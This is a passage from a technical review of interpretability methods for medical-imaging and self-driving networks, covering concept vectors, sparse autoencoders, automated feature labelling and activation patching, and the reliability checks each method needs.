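The results for texture fit medical practice, since pathologists treat unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality. The results for the Euler number are a reason for caution about the t-test on TCAV scores. The Euler number's regression was so unstable that its vector may have been a random direction, yet the test gave a p-value of 0.01, right at the study's threshold. The test on Br gave a p-value of 1.0. Graziani and colleagues also ran a much simpler check, correlating each measure directly with the network's output, and it agreed with the texture results. The concept vectors also showed that the network represented the measures mostly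 in its early layers.

*On the Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Reyes, Meier and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar analysis of blood vessels in the retina. The network was more sensitive to the vessels' curvature and width when it classified normal images, and to how much they twisted when it classified diseased ones.

### Matching single units to concepts

Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection in 2017 to find concepts in single units instead of directions. The method needs images in which people have outlined the concept. For each unit, software keeps the most strongly activated part of the feature map, scales it to the size of the image, and measures its overlap (intersection over union) with the outlined regions across the dataset. If a unit's activated regions overlap well with outlines of blood vessels, for example, the unit counts as a vessel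 detector.

A single unit is a special case of a concept vector, with a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) explain that single units are often too restrictive because several units may respond to the same concept, one unit may respond to several unrelated concepts, and a network usually represents more concepts than it has units. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features, are one response, but the paper mainly uses concept vectors, on skin photographs, images of the gut, chest X-rays and heart recordings. The researchers multiply each image's activations by the vector for an artefact such as a plaster or a ruler, and people check the highest-scoring images. The corrected labels give a better vector, and the process repeats. This use is modest but practical, because a person catches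 the vector's mistakes.

Dissection, like probing, does not show whether a network uses a concept, because a unit may match the concept perfectly without affecting the output. The networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained largely did not need their specialised units.

### When the vector is unstable

A concept vector can change when researchers draw new examples. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) computed each of its vectors for atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung) from 250 X-rays with the condition and 250 without. The similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.

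| Vectors compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two single vectors, both from NIH X-rays | 0.27 |
| Two single vectors, both from CheXpert | 0.22 |
| One single vector from each | 0.10 |
| Two averaged vectors, both from NIH X-rays | 0.97 |
| One averaged vector from each | 0.41 |

Averaging makes the vectors highly repeatable within a dataset. The paper also treats the improvement across datasets as evidence of robustness, but a value of 0.41 still indicates a large difference between vectors that should represent the same disease. The averaged vectors may partly represent things that accompany atelectasis at one hospital but not the other, which more averaging would not remove.

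Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, show mathematically that a concept vector can also depend strongly on the "non-concept" images used for comparison, which researchers often choose arbitrarily. They consider this a weakness that an attacker could exploit. It could also mislead a hospital without any attack, because if the comparison X-rays came from a different scanner than the concept X-rays, the vector would partly represent the scanner. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) and *α-TCAV* (2026) study the randomness that this choice of images introduces. It seems reasonable to expect anyone who bases a safety claim on a concept vector to report how much the vector varies.

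### When the vector points the wrong way

A perfectly stable vector can still be wrong. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found in *Navigating Neural Space* that vectors from linear classifiers have the same problem with suppressors as other explanations. The classifier is trained to separate images with the concept from images without it, so it also uses unrelated activations, called distractors, if they help cancel noise.

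Suppose the two features in the earlier example of suppressor variables are activations and the target is a concept. Only the first activation depends on the concept, so the true concept direction is (1, 0), but the best classifier's weights are (0.70, −0.71), about 45 degrees off. Now suppose the network's score for some disease depends only on the second activation, so that its gradient is (0, 1) for every image. Moving in the true concept direction has no effect on the disease score. But the sensitivity along the classifier's vector is −0.71 for every image, so the TCAV score is 0, which would normally mean that the concept consistently counts against the disease.

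The correction, called Pattern-CAV, uses the covariance between the activations and the concept label $t$. If the label has only two values, this is the same direction as the difference between the average activations with and without the concept:

$$v_{\text{pattern}}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}\;\propto\;\bar a_{\text{with}}-\bar a_{\text{without}}$$

In the example, the difference is (2, 0), which points exactly the right way. The sensitivity is then zero, as it should be.

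Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues tested this on images to which they could add a concept, such as a timestamp on photographs of melanoma or extra brightness on X-rays of children's hands. Comparing the activations for the same image with and without the addition gave the true direction. Pattern-CAV was closer to this direction than ordinary vectors were in all 13 convolution layers of one network, on all three datasets. Ordinary vectors were better for detecting whether an image contained the concept. The same group used Pattern-CAV to train networks not to rely on shortcuts. *ConEx* (2026), which draws a separate heatmap for each concept, also computes its vectors from the difference in averages.

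Pattern-CAV does not solve the problem of correlated concepts. If most of the example X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest drain and few of the comparison X-rays do, the difference in averages includes the drain. The resulting vector would be stable and represent the examples accurately, but "collapsed lung" would be the wrong name for it. Kim and colleagues suggest training a vector to separate two related concepts directly, such as brown hair and black hair. For the lung, that would mean collecting enough X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains, rather than improving the formula.

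### Encoded is not the same as used

A network encodes a property if a probe can read it from the activations, and uses it if the output depends on it. A network can encode a property without using it. Suppose a network has two activations whose sum gives its disease score and whose difference gives the patient's sex. A probe could identify sex perfectly, but raising the first activation and lowering the second by the same amount would change the sex signal without changing the disease score. Glocker and colleagues therefore compare a probe to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

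Yeonsu Kim, Yangwon Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured both encoding and use on 230,697 chest X-rays from 60,518 patients at one hospital. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of six general-purpose networks to detect ten findings, such as fluid in the lungs. To measure use, they subtracted the part of the activations that a patient characteristic could linearly predict, retrained the classifiers, and recorded how far the AUC fell.

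| Characteristic | Encoded: AUC of a probe | Used: fall in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to read from the activations but mattered most to the diagnoses. This makes medical sense because heart failure causes some of the findings. Across 24 characteristics, the strength of the statistical link between a characteristic and a finding explained about half of the variation in how much the network used the characteristic.

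The method has limits that matter for safety. After the removal, a nonlinear probe could still identify sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so a more complex classifier might have used them. The classifiers were also retrained, so they could have made up for the lost information using other activations, as networks can under remove-and-retrain. Only one of the six networks had been trained specifically on chest X-rays, whereas hospitals often use networks adapted to the task. The study is good evidence that a model can encode a concept strongly without relying on it heavily, but weaker evidence that any particular product ignores race.

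### What follows from encoded race?

Banerjee and colleagues consider a model's ability to recognise race an "enormous risk", even without proof that the model uses it. If a model misclassified Black patients because of their race, radiologists could not tell from the X-ray, since they cannot see what the model has detected. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* finds that models for X-ray, eye and skin images encode age, race and sex, and argues that this encoding leads to unequal performance. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes testing that argument more directly, by measuring whether performance becomes less fair as encoding gets stronger.

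Other results suggest that the encoding of race is often not the cause of gaps in accuracy between racial groups. In the data of Yeonsu Kim and colleagues, the AUC for a finding differed by an average of 0.069 between the best and worst of four racial groups. Removing race from the activations only reduced the gap in the six main networks from 0.071 to 0.070. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 299 models on X-rays from two hospitals and found no significant difference in AUC between races in any of them. The rate of false alarms differed significantly between races in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other. Pretraining on racially balanced data did not help. The median difference was 0.096 with balanced data and 0.089 with the original data.

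These two results are compatible with a model that ranks patients about equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall. A single cut-off then produces more false alarms in that group. Removing race from the representation would not necessarily fix this imbalance, and a probe for race would not detect it.

Glocker and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they adjusted the CheXpert test set so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, the differences in error rates disappeared for X-rays with no finding but remained for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The network detected 78% of effusion cases in White patients and 72% in Black patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the network used race, though they warn that their methods could miss a weak effect. A hospital needs to know about that gap whatever its cause,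 and the researchers found it by comparing error rates across groups rather than by using the probe.

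## How can one find and check concepts that nobody named in advance?

A concept vector can test only for a concept somebody has already thought of. If nobody suspects that a network diagnoses collapsed lungs from chest drains, nobody will collect pictures of drains to test it. Researchers can instead search a network's activations for recurring patterns and name them afterwards. This can reveal concepts nobody expected, but the names can be wrong.

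### Why single units respond to several things

Searching for these patterns in single units works poorly, because many units respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with a few hundred units can represent thousands of features if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and only a few features occur in any one image. With more features than units, the directions can't all be at right angles, so the features share units.

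For example, a layer with two activations could represent three features in evenly spaced directions: (1, 0) for a chest drain, (−0.5, 0.87) for fluid around the lungs and (−0.5, −0.87) for a pacemaker. The first activation changes with all three features, and because fluid and a pacemaker both change it by −0.5, it can't be used alone to tell them apart.

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) tested whether representations add up in this way in MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and their reports. They pasted pairs of X-rays onto a blank canvas and predicted the combined image's activations from a weighted sum of the separate images' activations. The predicted and real activations had a similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This is weak support for superposition, because a network that averages over positions in an image might pass the test whatever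 its features were.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates the features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features drawn from a large set. The original network stays unchanged. The standard version has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}\qquad L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

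Here $x$ is the list of activations for one image. The encoder turns $x$ into $z$, which gives the strength of each feature, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of the activations, $\hat x$. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Suppose that training on the two-activation layer has produced an encoder whose rows are the three directions above, a decoder whose columns are the same directions, and biases of zero:

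| Image shows | Activations | Drain, fluid, pacemaker features | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Fluid | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 |
| Pacemaker | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 |
| Drain and fluid | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |

With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is 0.1 for each of the first three images and 0.35 for the last. When a drain and fluid occur together, their directions partly cancel, so the autoencoder detects both at half strength. The method therefore works best when few features are active at once.

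Real autoencoders are much larger. Renzulli and colleagues rewrote MedCLIP's 512 activations as 8,192 features, about 30% of which never became active. Newer designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features. Matryoshka autoencoders also nest small sets of features inside larger ones, so that the small sets capture broad patterns and the larger ones add detail.

Each column of the decoder is a direction, like a concept vector, but nobody had to supply examples of the concept. The features come without names, and there are thousands of them, so researchers usually show a large AI model the examples that activate each feature most strongly and ask it what the examples have in common.

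### What the usual scores measure

| Score | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction ($R^2$, or explained variance) | The share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces | Whether its features match those of the network |
| Sparsity | How few features are active per image | Whether the active features mean anything |
| Downstream performance kept | How well a classifier does with the features instead of the original activations | Whether the original network uses them |
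| Agreement with automatic labels | How well a model can tell from the label which examples activate the feature | Whether the label names the right one of several things that occur together |

A feature can do well on all four and still have the wrong label. As with concept vectors, a feature that responds to chest drains could be labeled "collapsed lung". It could still help to reconstruct the activations, be active in few images and improve a classifier for collapsed lungs, and the label would fit most of the images that activate it.

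### Sparse autoencoders on medical images

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used 909,873 image slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. They trained autoencoders on BiomedParse, a network made for biomedical images, and on DINOv3, a general-purpose network, using 32 different settings for each. As a control, they did the same with a copy of BiomedParse that had random weights. The classification tasks were to identify anatomy, not disease.

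| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, $R^2$ | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| AUC with the original activations | 0.907 | 0.912 | – |
| Share of that AUC kept with ten features | 87.8% | 82.4% | – |
| AUC with autoencoder features | about 0.82 at the chosen setting | about 0.85 at the chosen setting | 0.606–0.651 |

The 87.8% figure overstates how much performance the ten features kept, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, which is already 55% of 0.907. The ten features reached an AUC of about 0.80, so they kept about 73% of the advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for ten numbers in place of 1,536.

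In the study's control, the autoencoder reproduced up to 91.5% of the variation in a random, untrained network, which is better than any of its results for DINOv3. But the random network's features were much less useful for identifying anatomy. A high $R^2$ is therefore poor evidence that features are meaningful, while downstream performance at least separates trained networks from random ones.

To name the features, Wesp and colleagues gave MedGemma, Google's medical model for images and text, five images that strongly activated each feature, along with details such as the type of scan. In a separate run, they gave MedGemma the images and asked it to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 83 of 100 features from DINOv3 and 70 of 100 from BiomedParse, compared with the 20 expected from guessing. But the test used the 100 features from each model whose images were most consistent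 in the organs they showed. The wrong descriptions came from other features at random, so MedGemma could sometimes succeed by telling an abdominal CT from a knee MRI, which is easier than telling two lung diseases apart.

Renzulli and colleagues used MedGemma to test the labels of autoencoder features from chest X-rays. For each feature, MedGemma was given images, half of which activated the feature, and sorted them by whether they matched the label. It was right more than 70% of the time for 21 distinct features, compared with two of MedCLIP's original units. The counts alone are not a fair comparison because the autoencoder had 16 times as many features as MedCLIP had units, but the share with high accuracy was also larger for the autoencoder. Accuracy dropped when the researchers shuffled the labels between features, so the labels carried some information about the features.

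Many of the 21 labels describe combinations. One lists a collapsed lung, air under the skin and "multiple lines/tubes in place". The feature may respond to very ill patients, or it may respond to tubes and have a label that also lists what usually accompanies them. The detection score cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

In *MedConcept*, Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026) named features from 3D abdominal CT scans by comparing each feature's direction with the representations of terms from a medical vocabulary and choosing the nearest term. This gives every feature a name, however poor the match. They then used MedGemma to judge whether the patient's radiology report supported the names of the most active features. In one dataset of 25,494 scans, the median share of supported names was about 0.30–0.35. In another, with 9,262 scans, it was below 0.1, and more than 80% of the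 names were either unsupported or contradicted by the reports.

A feature's name may be correct even if the patient's report doesn't support it, because reports omit many findings. Names that the reports do support are also hard to interpret, because the study has no random or shuffled control. If most patients' reports mention the liver, a feature named after the liver will often match by chance. Comparing each patient's features with another patient's report would show how often that happens.

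In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) scored nearly all of the features they found in MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. Of 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) had labels that predicted their activity well, with an F1 score above 0.75. F1 combines the share of predicted activations that are real with the share of real activations that the label predicts. About 46% of the features scored below 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

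Bouzid and colleagues also added a feature's direction to the model's activations as it wrote, to see whether the reports changed as the feature's label suggested. Usually, other content changed more than the intended content. The best feature changed the intended content and nothing else in only 11.3% of reports. One feature's label concerned notifying someone of findings by telephone, but strengthening it made the model add a collapsed lung and extra fluid to one patient's report. Radiologists phone colleagues about urgent findings, so the feature may have represented urgency more than phone calls. The intervention may also have been too crude, since it added the same amount to every word. Either way, a good label score did not let the researchers predict what the feature would do.

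### SemanticLens and the melanoma audit

A label is also of little use for a safety audit without a measure of how much the network relies on the feature. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, combined the two. Their experiments used single units, but the method also works with features from a sparse autoencoder:

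1. For each unit, find the images that activate it most strongly, and crop them to the part that matters to the unit.
2. Pass the crops through a second model that represents images and text in the same space, and average the results.
3. Compare the average with the second model's representations of phrases such as "ragged border". Assign the closest phrase, or none if nothing matches better than an empty phrase does.
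4. Measure how much each unit contributes to the network's decisions, by passing the output score back through the layers.

Auditors list some phrases as valid reasons for a decision and others as spurious ones. They can then find concepts that nobody named by examining units that matter to the decision but match neither list. In a photograph classifier, some units that mattered for recognising an ox matched none of the phrases. The images associated with these units showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. The researchers then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox. The classifier included "ox" in its top five answers for more than half of these pictures.

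Dreyer and colleagues audited a network trained to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions. They turned the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use to look for melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving) into phrases such as "asymmetric lesion", "blue-white veil" and "crusty surface". Using a second model trained on skin images, they found some units that matched these signs. Other units matched red skin and blue band-aids, which the network used as strong evidence for the "other" class, and measurement scales, which it used slightly more for melanoma. A band-aid beside a melanoma could therefore make the network less likely to classify it as melanoma.

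Earlier studies had already reported these artefacts, and the researchers had put them on the list of spurious phrases, so the audit did not discover them. The researchers used it to locate the units involved and measure how much they mattered. They then tested two repairs. In one, they removed the 40 units, out of 512 in one layer, that they had linked to artefacts. In the other, they retrained the network on images with artefacts added at random. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on images without artefacts. But when the researchers tinted images red, the network without the 40 units still lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on lesions other than melanoma. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity to artefacts.

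If only those 40 units had carried information about red skin, removing them should have solved the problem. Units with other labels or none probably carried it too, as one would expect from superposition. The audit correctly identified the network's reliance on red skin, but its list of the responsible units was incomplete.

### Comparing features with random ones

The random network in the study by Wesp and colleagues showed that good reconstruction proves little, and work on language models shows a similar weakness in label scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that, in many settings, the label scores were similar to those for trained models. The labels may still have been accurate, because features from the random models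 mostly responded to one word or a few, which made them easy to describe. But such features reflect the text more than anything the model has learned. *SAEBench* (2025) likewise reports only slightly higher label scores for a trained model than for a random one, although the trained model did much better on most of the tests that used human labels.

Wesp and colleagues left the random network out of their labelling test because it had so little semantic structure. It would have been a useful comparison, because even an untrained network responds differently to a CT slice of the chest and an MRI slice of the knee. If MedGemma could also match descriptions to the random network's features, DINOv3's 83 out of 100 would be less impressive.

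In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers built from about 20 of 3,200 known features. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real data. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones. If medical networks behave the same way, an autoencoder could miss what a safety audit most needs to find, such as a rare disease or an artefact from one scanner.

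They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts fixed at or near random values. These restricted versions scored about as well as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for label agreement and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. The standard scores therefore do not distinguish a good set of features from a largely arbitrary one. Autoencoders may still find real features, since one of the four designs recovered 99.9% of the artificial features when all were equally common. The test is easy to repeat on a medical network.

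### Matching annotations and editing images

A stricter test replaces automatic labels with human ones. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used photographs of birds and everyday scenes in which people had already marked attributes or objects. For each attribute, they looked for up to three features that were active on the images marked with it. They allowed more than one because an autoencoder may split "striped belly" into a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies.

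A match can still be a coincidence, for example if birds with striped bellies usually sit on branches. The researchers therefore used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, while leaving the rest of the picture alone. They checked whether the matched features responded, using this score:

$$T=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

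Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the change in how often the features for the added attribute are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same change for the removed attribute. Suppose the "spotted" features are active in 10% of the pictures before the edit and 70% after it, while the "plain" features fall from 80% to 30%. The score is then 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a possible 2.

The score fell to nearly zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, whereas three existing measures did not reliably distinguish these from trained autoencoders. The score also revealed false matches. In one design, larger autoencoders matched the bird annotations better but responded much worse to the edits. A larger autoencoder has more features, so it is more likely that one of them happens to be active on the right images.

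This is the most convincing of the checks, but hospitals would find it hard to copy. It can test a newly found feature only after somebody has named and annotated what the feature might represent. It also needs clean edits. The researchers rejected 36% of the 2,504 edited scenes they inspected, even though all had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object remained. A faint trace of a chest drain in an edited X-ray would probably be harder to notice. The control was also an untrained autoencoder, which is easier to beat than an autoencoder trained on a random network.

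### When the labelling model is wrong

Most medical studies cannot afford to have experts label thousands of features, so they depend on a second model. Wesp and colleagues and Renzulli and colleagues both used MedGemma to write and judge the labels. Even with different prompts for the two tasks, a wrong label can score well if the model makes the same mistake in both. For example, skin folds on an X-ray can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. If MedGemma confused the two, it would label a feature for skin folds "collapsed lung". As the judge, it would then correctly pick out the X-rays that activate the feature, because it would again mistake the folds for a collapsed lung. The label would get a high score, and comparing it with shuffled labels would not reveal the error, because those would score lower.

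MedGemma is a particular concern. *PSF-Med* (2026) examines cases in which it and other medical models change their answers when someone rewords the question. Bouzid and colleagues doubted that their labelling model, GPT-4o, could read chest X-rays reliably, so they gave it only text. This avoided errors from misreading the images, but the labels could not describe anything in the image that the text left out. SemanticLens is similarly limited because its second model cannot match a unit to a sign that the model itself does not represent.

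Using a different model as the judge would help, as long as the two models do not share blind spots. Radiologists could also label a random sample of features without seeing the automatic labels, which would show how often the automatic labels are wrong. Wesp et al. and Renzulli et al. both call for expert evaluation.

Researchers can also test a feature before trusting any name for it. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extracted 4,285 features from the abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results of 14,652 patients. It tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses one to four years later, and found 4,463 links involving 397 features. Of these links, 69.3% replicated in other patients from the same site and 74.3% at a second site. At a third site, where the researchers could test only features from scans and reports, 54.7% replicated. Only 26.8% of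 the original links remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, smoking and related features.

The feature linked to the most diagnoses came from the CT scans, and nobody could name it. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 52 of those links remained after the adjustment. It was more common in patients who had had their gallbladder removed, but that did not explain the predictions. Haque and colleagues used the same CT network, and their naming rule would have given this feature the nearest word in the vocabulary. Holland and colleagues suggest that it may be a sign of disease that doctors have not yet recognised. It could also be a mixture of known signs, or of unrecorded illnesses that the patients already had.

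## What has been measured inside driving networks?

Engineers at the chip company NVIDIA trained a convolutional network, later called PilotNet, to turn images from a car's front camera into steering commands by copying human drivers. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) introduced a heatmap method to show what such networks relied on, fast enough to run in a moving car. It averages the feature maps of each convolution layer into one map. Starting with the deepest map, it enlarges the map, multiplies it by the map of the layer before, and repeats this with the result until it reaches the input image. The method took 2.0 milliseconds per image, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

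The evidence for the method was mostly example images in which the heatmap highlighted lane markings, and according to a footnote, no standard measure of such methods existed. The examples also could not reveal that the method uses only the convolution layers. Scrambling the later layers, which turn the convolution layers' activations into a steering angle, would ruin the steering without changing the heatmap.

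A year later, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, tested PilotNet's heatmaps by shifting parts of 200 images sideways. When they shifted only the highlighted regions, with a margin of 30 pixels, the steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and far more than when they shifted only the background. They did not shift random regions of the same size, which would have shown how much of the effect came from area alone.

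Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, studied a network with a built-in attention map, which assigns a weight to each position in a 10 by 20 grid. They grouped the positions with high weights into regions, blacked out one region at a time, and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. On two sets of driving video, 62% and 58% of the regions made no real difference, so most of what a passenger would see highlighted on the raw attention map did not affect the steering on its own. Some of those regions may have mattered in combination, though. If a network can follow either the left or the right lane marking, covering just one changes little.

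### Separate modules and end-to-end models

Many driving systems are pipelines. One network finds pedestrians and cars, other software predicts where they will go, and a planner chooses a path. An end-to-end model does all of this in one network, from camera images to path. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) explains that this is appealing because hand-designed interfaces between modules can fail to pass on crucial information. But engineers also use those interfaces for testing, and *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) notes that an end-to-end model lacks clear points at which to test each module.

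Because a pedestrian detector has a narrow job, engineers can list concepts it ought to represent, such as heads and legs, and test for them. It is harder to list in advance what a network that plans a path should represent, so researchers have mostly searched planners for features with sparse autoencoders, which express each activation pattern as a combination of a few features.

### Body parts at different sizes

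A car must recognise pedestrians near and far. If a network represented distant legs differently from nearby ones, it might have a weakness at one distance that an average accuracy score would hide. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) tested for such differences with concept vectors for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes.

The vectors had to locate each body part, not just detect its presence somewhere in the image. At every position $p$ in a layer's feature maps, a small model computes:

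$$m(p)=\sigma\big(w\cdot a(p)+b\big)$$

Here $a(p)$ is the list of activations at that position, $w$ is the concept vector, which is the same at every position, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Software enlarges the map to the size of the image, marks every pixel above 0.5, and compares the marked area with the true body part by intersection over union. An earlier version of this method had scored below 0.05 on body parts, which a model could also get by marking the entire image. Schwalbe changed how the vectors were trained, and the new vectors clearly followed the body parts.

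The photographs came from COCO, a public collection labeled with the positions of people's joints but not their distance from the camera. Schwalbe therefore used each person's height in the image as a proxy for distance, and estimated that height from the spacing of the joints. "Far" people were 20–38% as tall as the image, "middle" people 38–71%, and "close" people 71–133%, so some close people extended beyond the frame.

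The first test used one vector per body part, trained on people of all sizes, and measured how well each vector worked on each size. Schwalbe ran the test on AlexNet and VGG16, which classify photographs, and on Mask R-CNN, which detects people and many other objects. The differences between sizes were no larger than expected, given that intersection over union penalises errors on small objects more heavily.

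The second test, run only on AlexNet and VGG16, trained a separate vector for each size. In the best layers, each of these vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means the same direction) with the vector for all sizes. The vectors for distant people differed the most. Schwalbe concluded that the networks represent body parts in mostly the same way at every size.

A similarity of 0.7 means the vectors are about 45 degrees apart, which is much closer than chance but far from identical. Some similarity was guaranteed because the images used for the all-sizes vector included those used for each of the other vectors. The similarity between two vectors trained on different images of people of the same size would have been a better baseline.

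The choice of networks and of people in the images matters more for road safety. None of the three networks was a dedicated pedestrian detector, and the 0.7 figure does not come from a detector at all. The study also left out people who took up less than 20% of the image height, who include many of the pedestrians a car needs to notice early. The categories describe size in the image rather than distance, so a nearby child and an adult further away could fall into the same one. The method would work on a dedicated pedestrian detector with better-chosen images.

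### How stable are these vectors?

If two engineers at the same company each compute a vector for "head", they should get roughly the same one. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, proposed a score for this, which they call stability:

$$S=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}F_1(v_i)}_{\text{separability}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i,v_j)}_{\text{consistency}}$$

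Each vector was trained $N=15$ times from different starting conditions. Separability is how well the vectors distinguish the concept from other concepts, measured by the F1 score. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. The overall score is the product of separability and consistency, so a vector has to do well on both.

The researchers tested heads, torsos and legs in three object detectors. They also compared three forms of vector. The full form has a weight for every feature map at every position, which can mean a huge number of weights. The other two first average the activations, either over positions or over feature maps. These are the results for YOLOv5, a widely used detector:

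| Form of the vector | Separability, first layer tested | Consistency, first layer tested | Stability, first layer tested | Best stability in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over positions | 0.749 | 0.977 | 0.732 | 0.915 |
| Averaged over feature maps | 0.427 | 0.522 | 0.223 | 0.399 |
| Full | 0.576 | 0.346 | 0.199 | 0.626 |

Averaging over positions worked best by a wide margin. It discards the location of the head but keeps which feature maps respond to it. Averaging over feature maps keeps the location but discards which maps respond, and heads and legs were barely distinguishable in the resulting vectors. The best stability was similar in the other two detectors, at 0.882 and 0.909.

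The consistency score also reveals a problem that accuracy alone would not. In the seventh layer tested, the full vectors had a high F1 score of 0.941, but their consistency was only 0.664 (an angle of about 48 degrees). The two engineers could each have an accurate detector for "head" and still draw different conclusions about how heads affect the network's output.

Mikriukov and colleagues also checked those conclusions. For 712 detected people, they computed whether each concept counted for or against the detection, once with the plain gradient and once with SmoothGrad, using 50 noisy copies of each image. The two methods agreed in at least 91% of cases in every layer of YOLOv5. That is reassuring for averages over many images, but an engineer investigating one missed pedestrian could get a different answer by changing the method.

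The study obtained its high stability scores under easy conditions. The researchers cut out 100 image patches per concept and pasted them onto random noise, so the heads, for example, never appeared in a busy street. All 15 runs drew on the same patches. For the chest X-ray vectors described earlier, new examples from the same hospital system reduced the similarity between single vectors to 0.27. Vectors for "head" from two cities or two cameras might also differ more than these results suggest. The study's most practical advice is to use at least 40 to 60 examples per concept, since 80 was usually only slightly better.

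### How activation patching works

A vector for "legs" can show that a detector represents legs. To find out whether a planner uses a feature, researchers can change the feature and see what happens to the output. Motzkus and Bernhard do this with activation patching:

1. Run the network on a scene and record its output.
2. Replace the value of one feature with that feature's average over the dataset, leaving all the other features alone.
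3. Run the rest of the network again and record the new output.
4. Repeat this for many scenes and average the size of the change.

$$I_{h,i}=\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\,\big|\,f_h(z)-f_h\big(z^{(i\leftarrow \bar z_i)}\big)\big|\,\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the list of feature values for a scene, $\bar z_i$ is the average value of feature $i$, and $f_h$ is one of the network's outputs. An invented example uses a feature for "car ahead", with an average value of 1, and an output that scores compliance with traffic lights:

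| Scene | Feature's value | Original output | Output after patching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue at a junction | 4 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Empty road | 0 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The influence of the feature on this output is the average change, 0.05. The formula drops the sign of each change, so it measures how much the output depends on the feature but not in which direction.

Patching every feature in every scene takes a lot of computing, so Motzkus and Bernhard first screen the features with a shortcut called attribution patching. It multiplies the gradient of the output by the feature's distance from its average. If the gradient in the first scene were 0.01, the estimate would be 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, but the true change is 0.08 because the output does not change in proportion to the feature. Motzkus and Bernhard use the estimate only to pick candidates, which they then patch.

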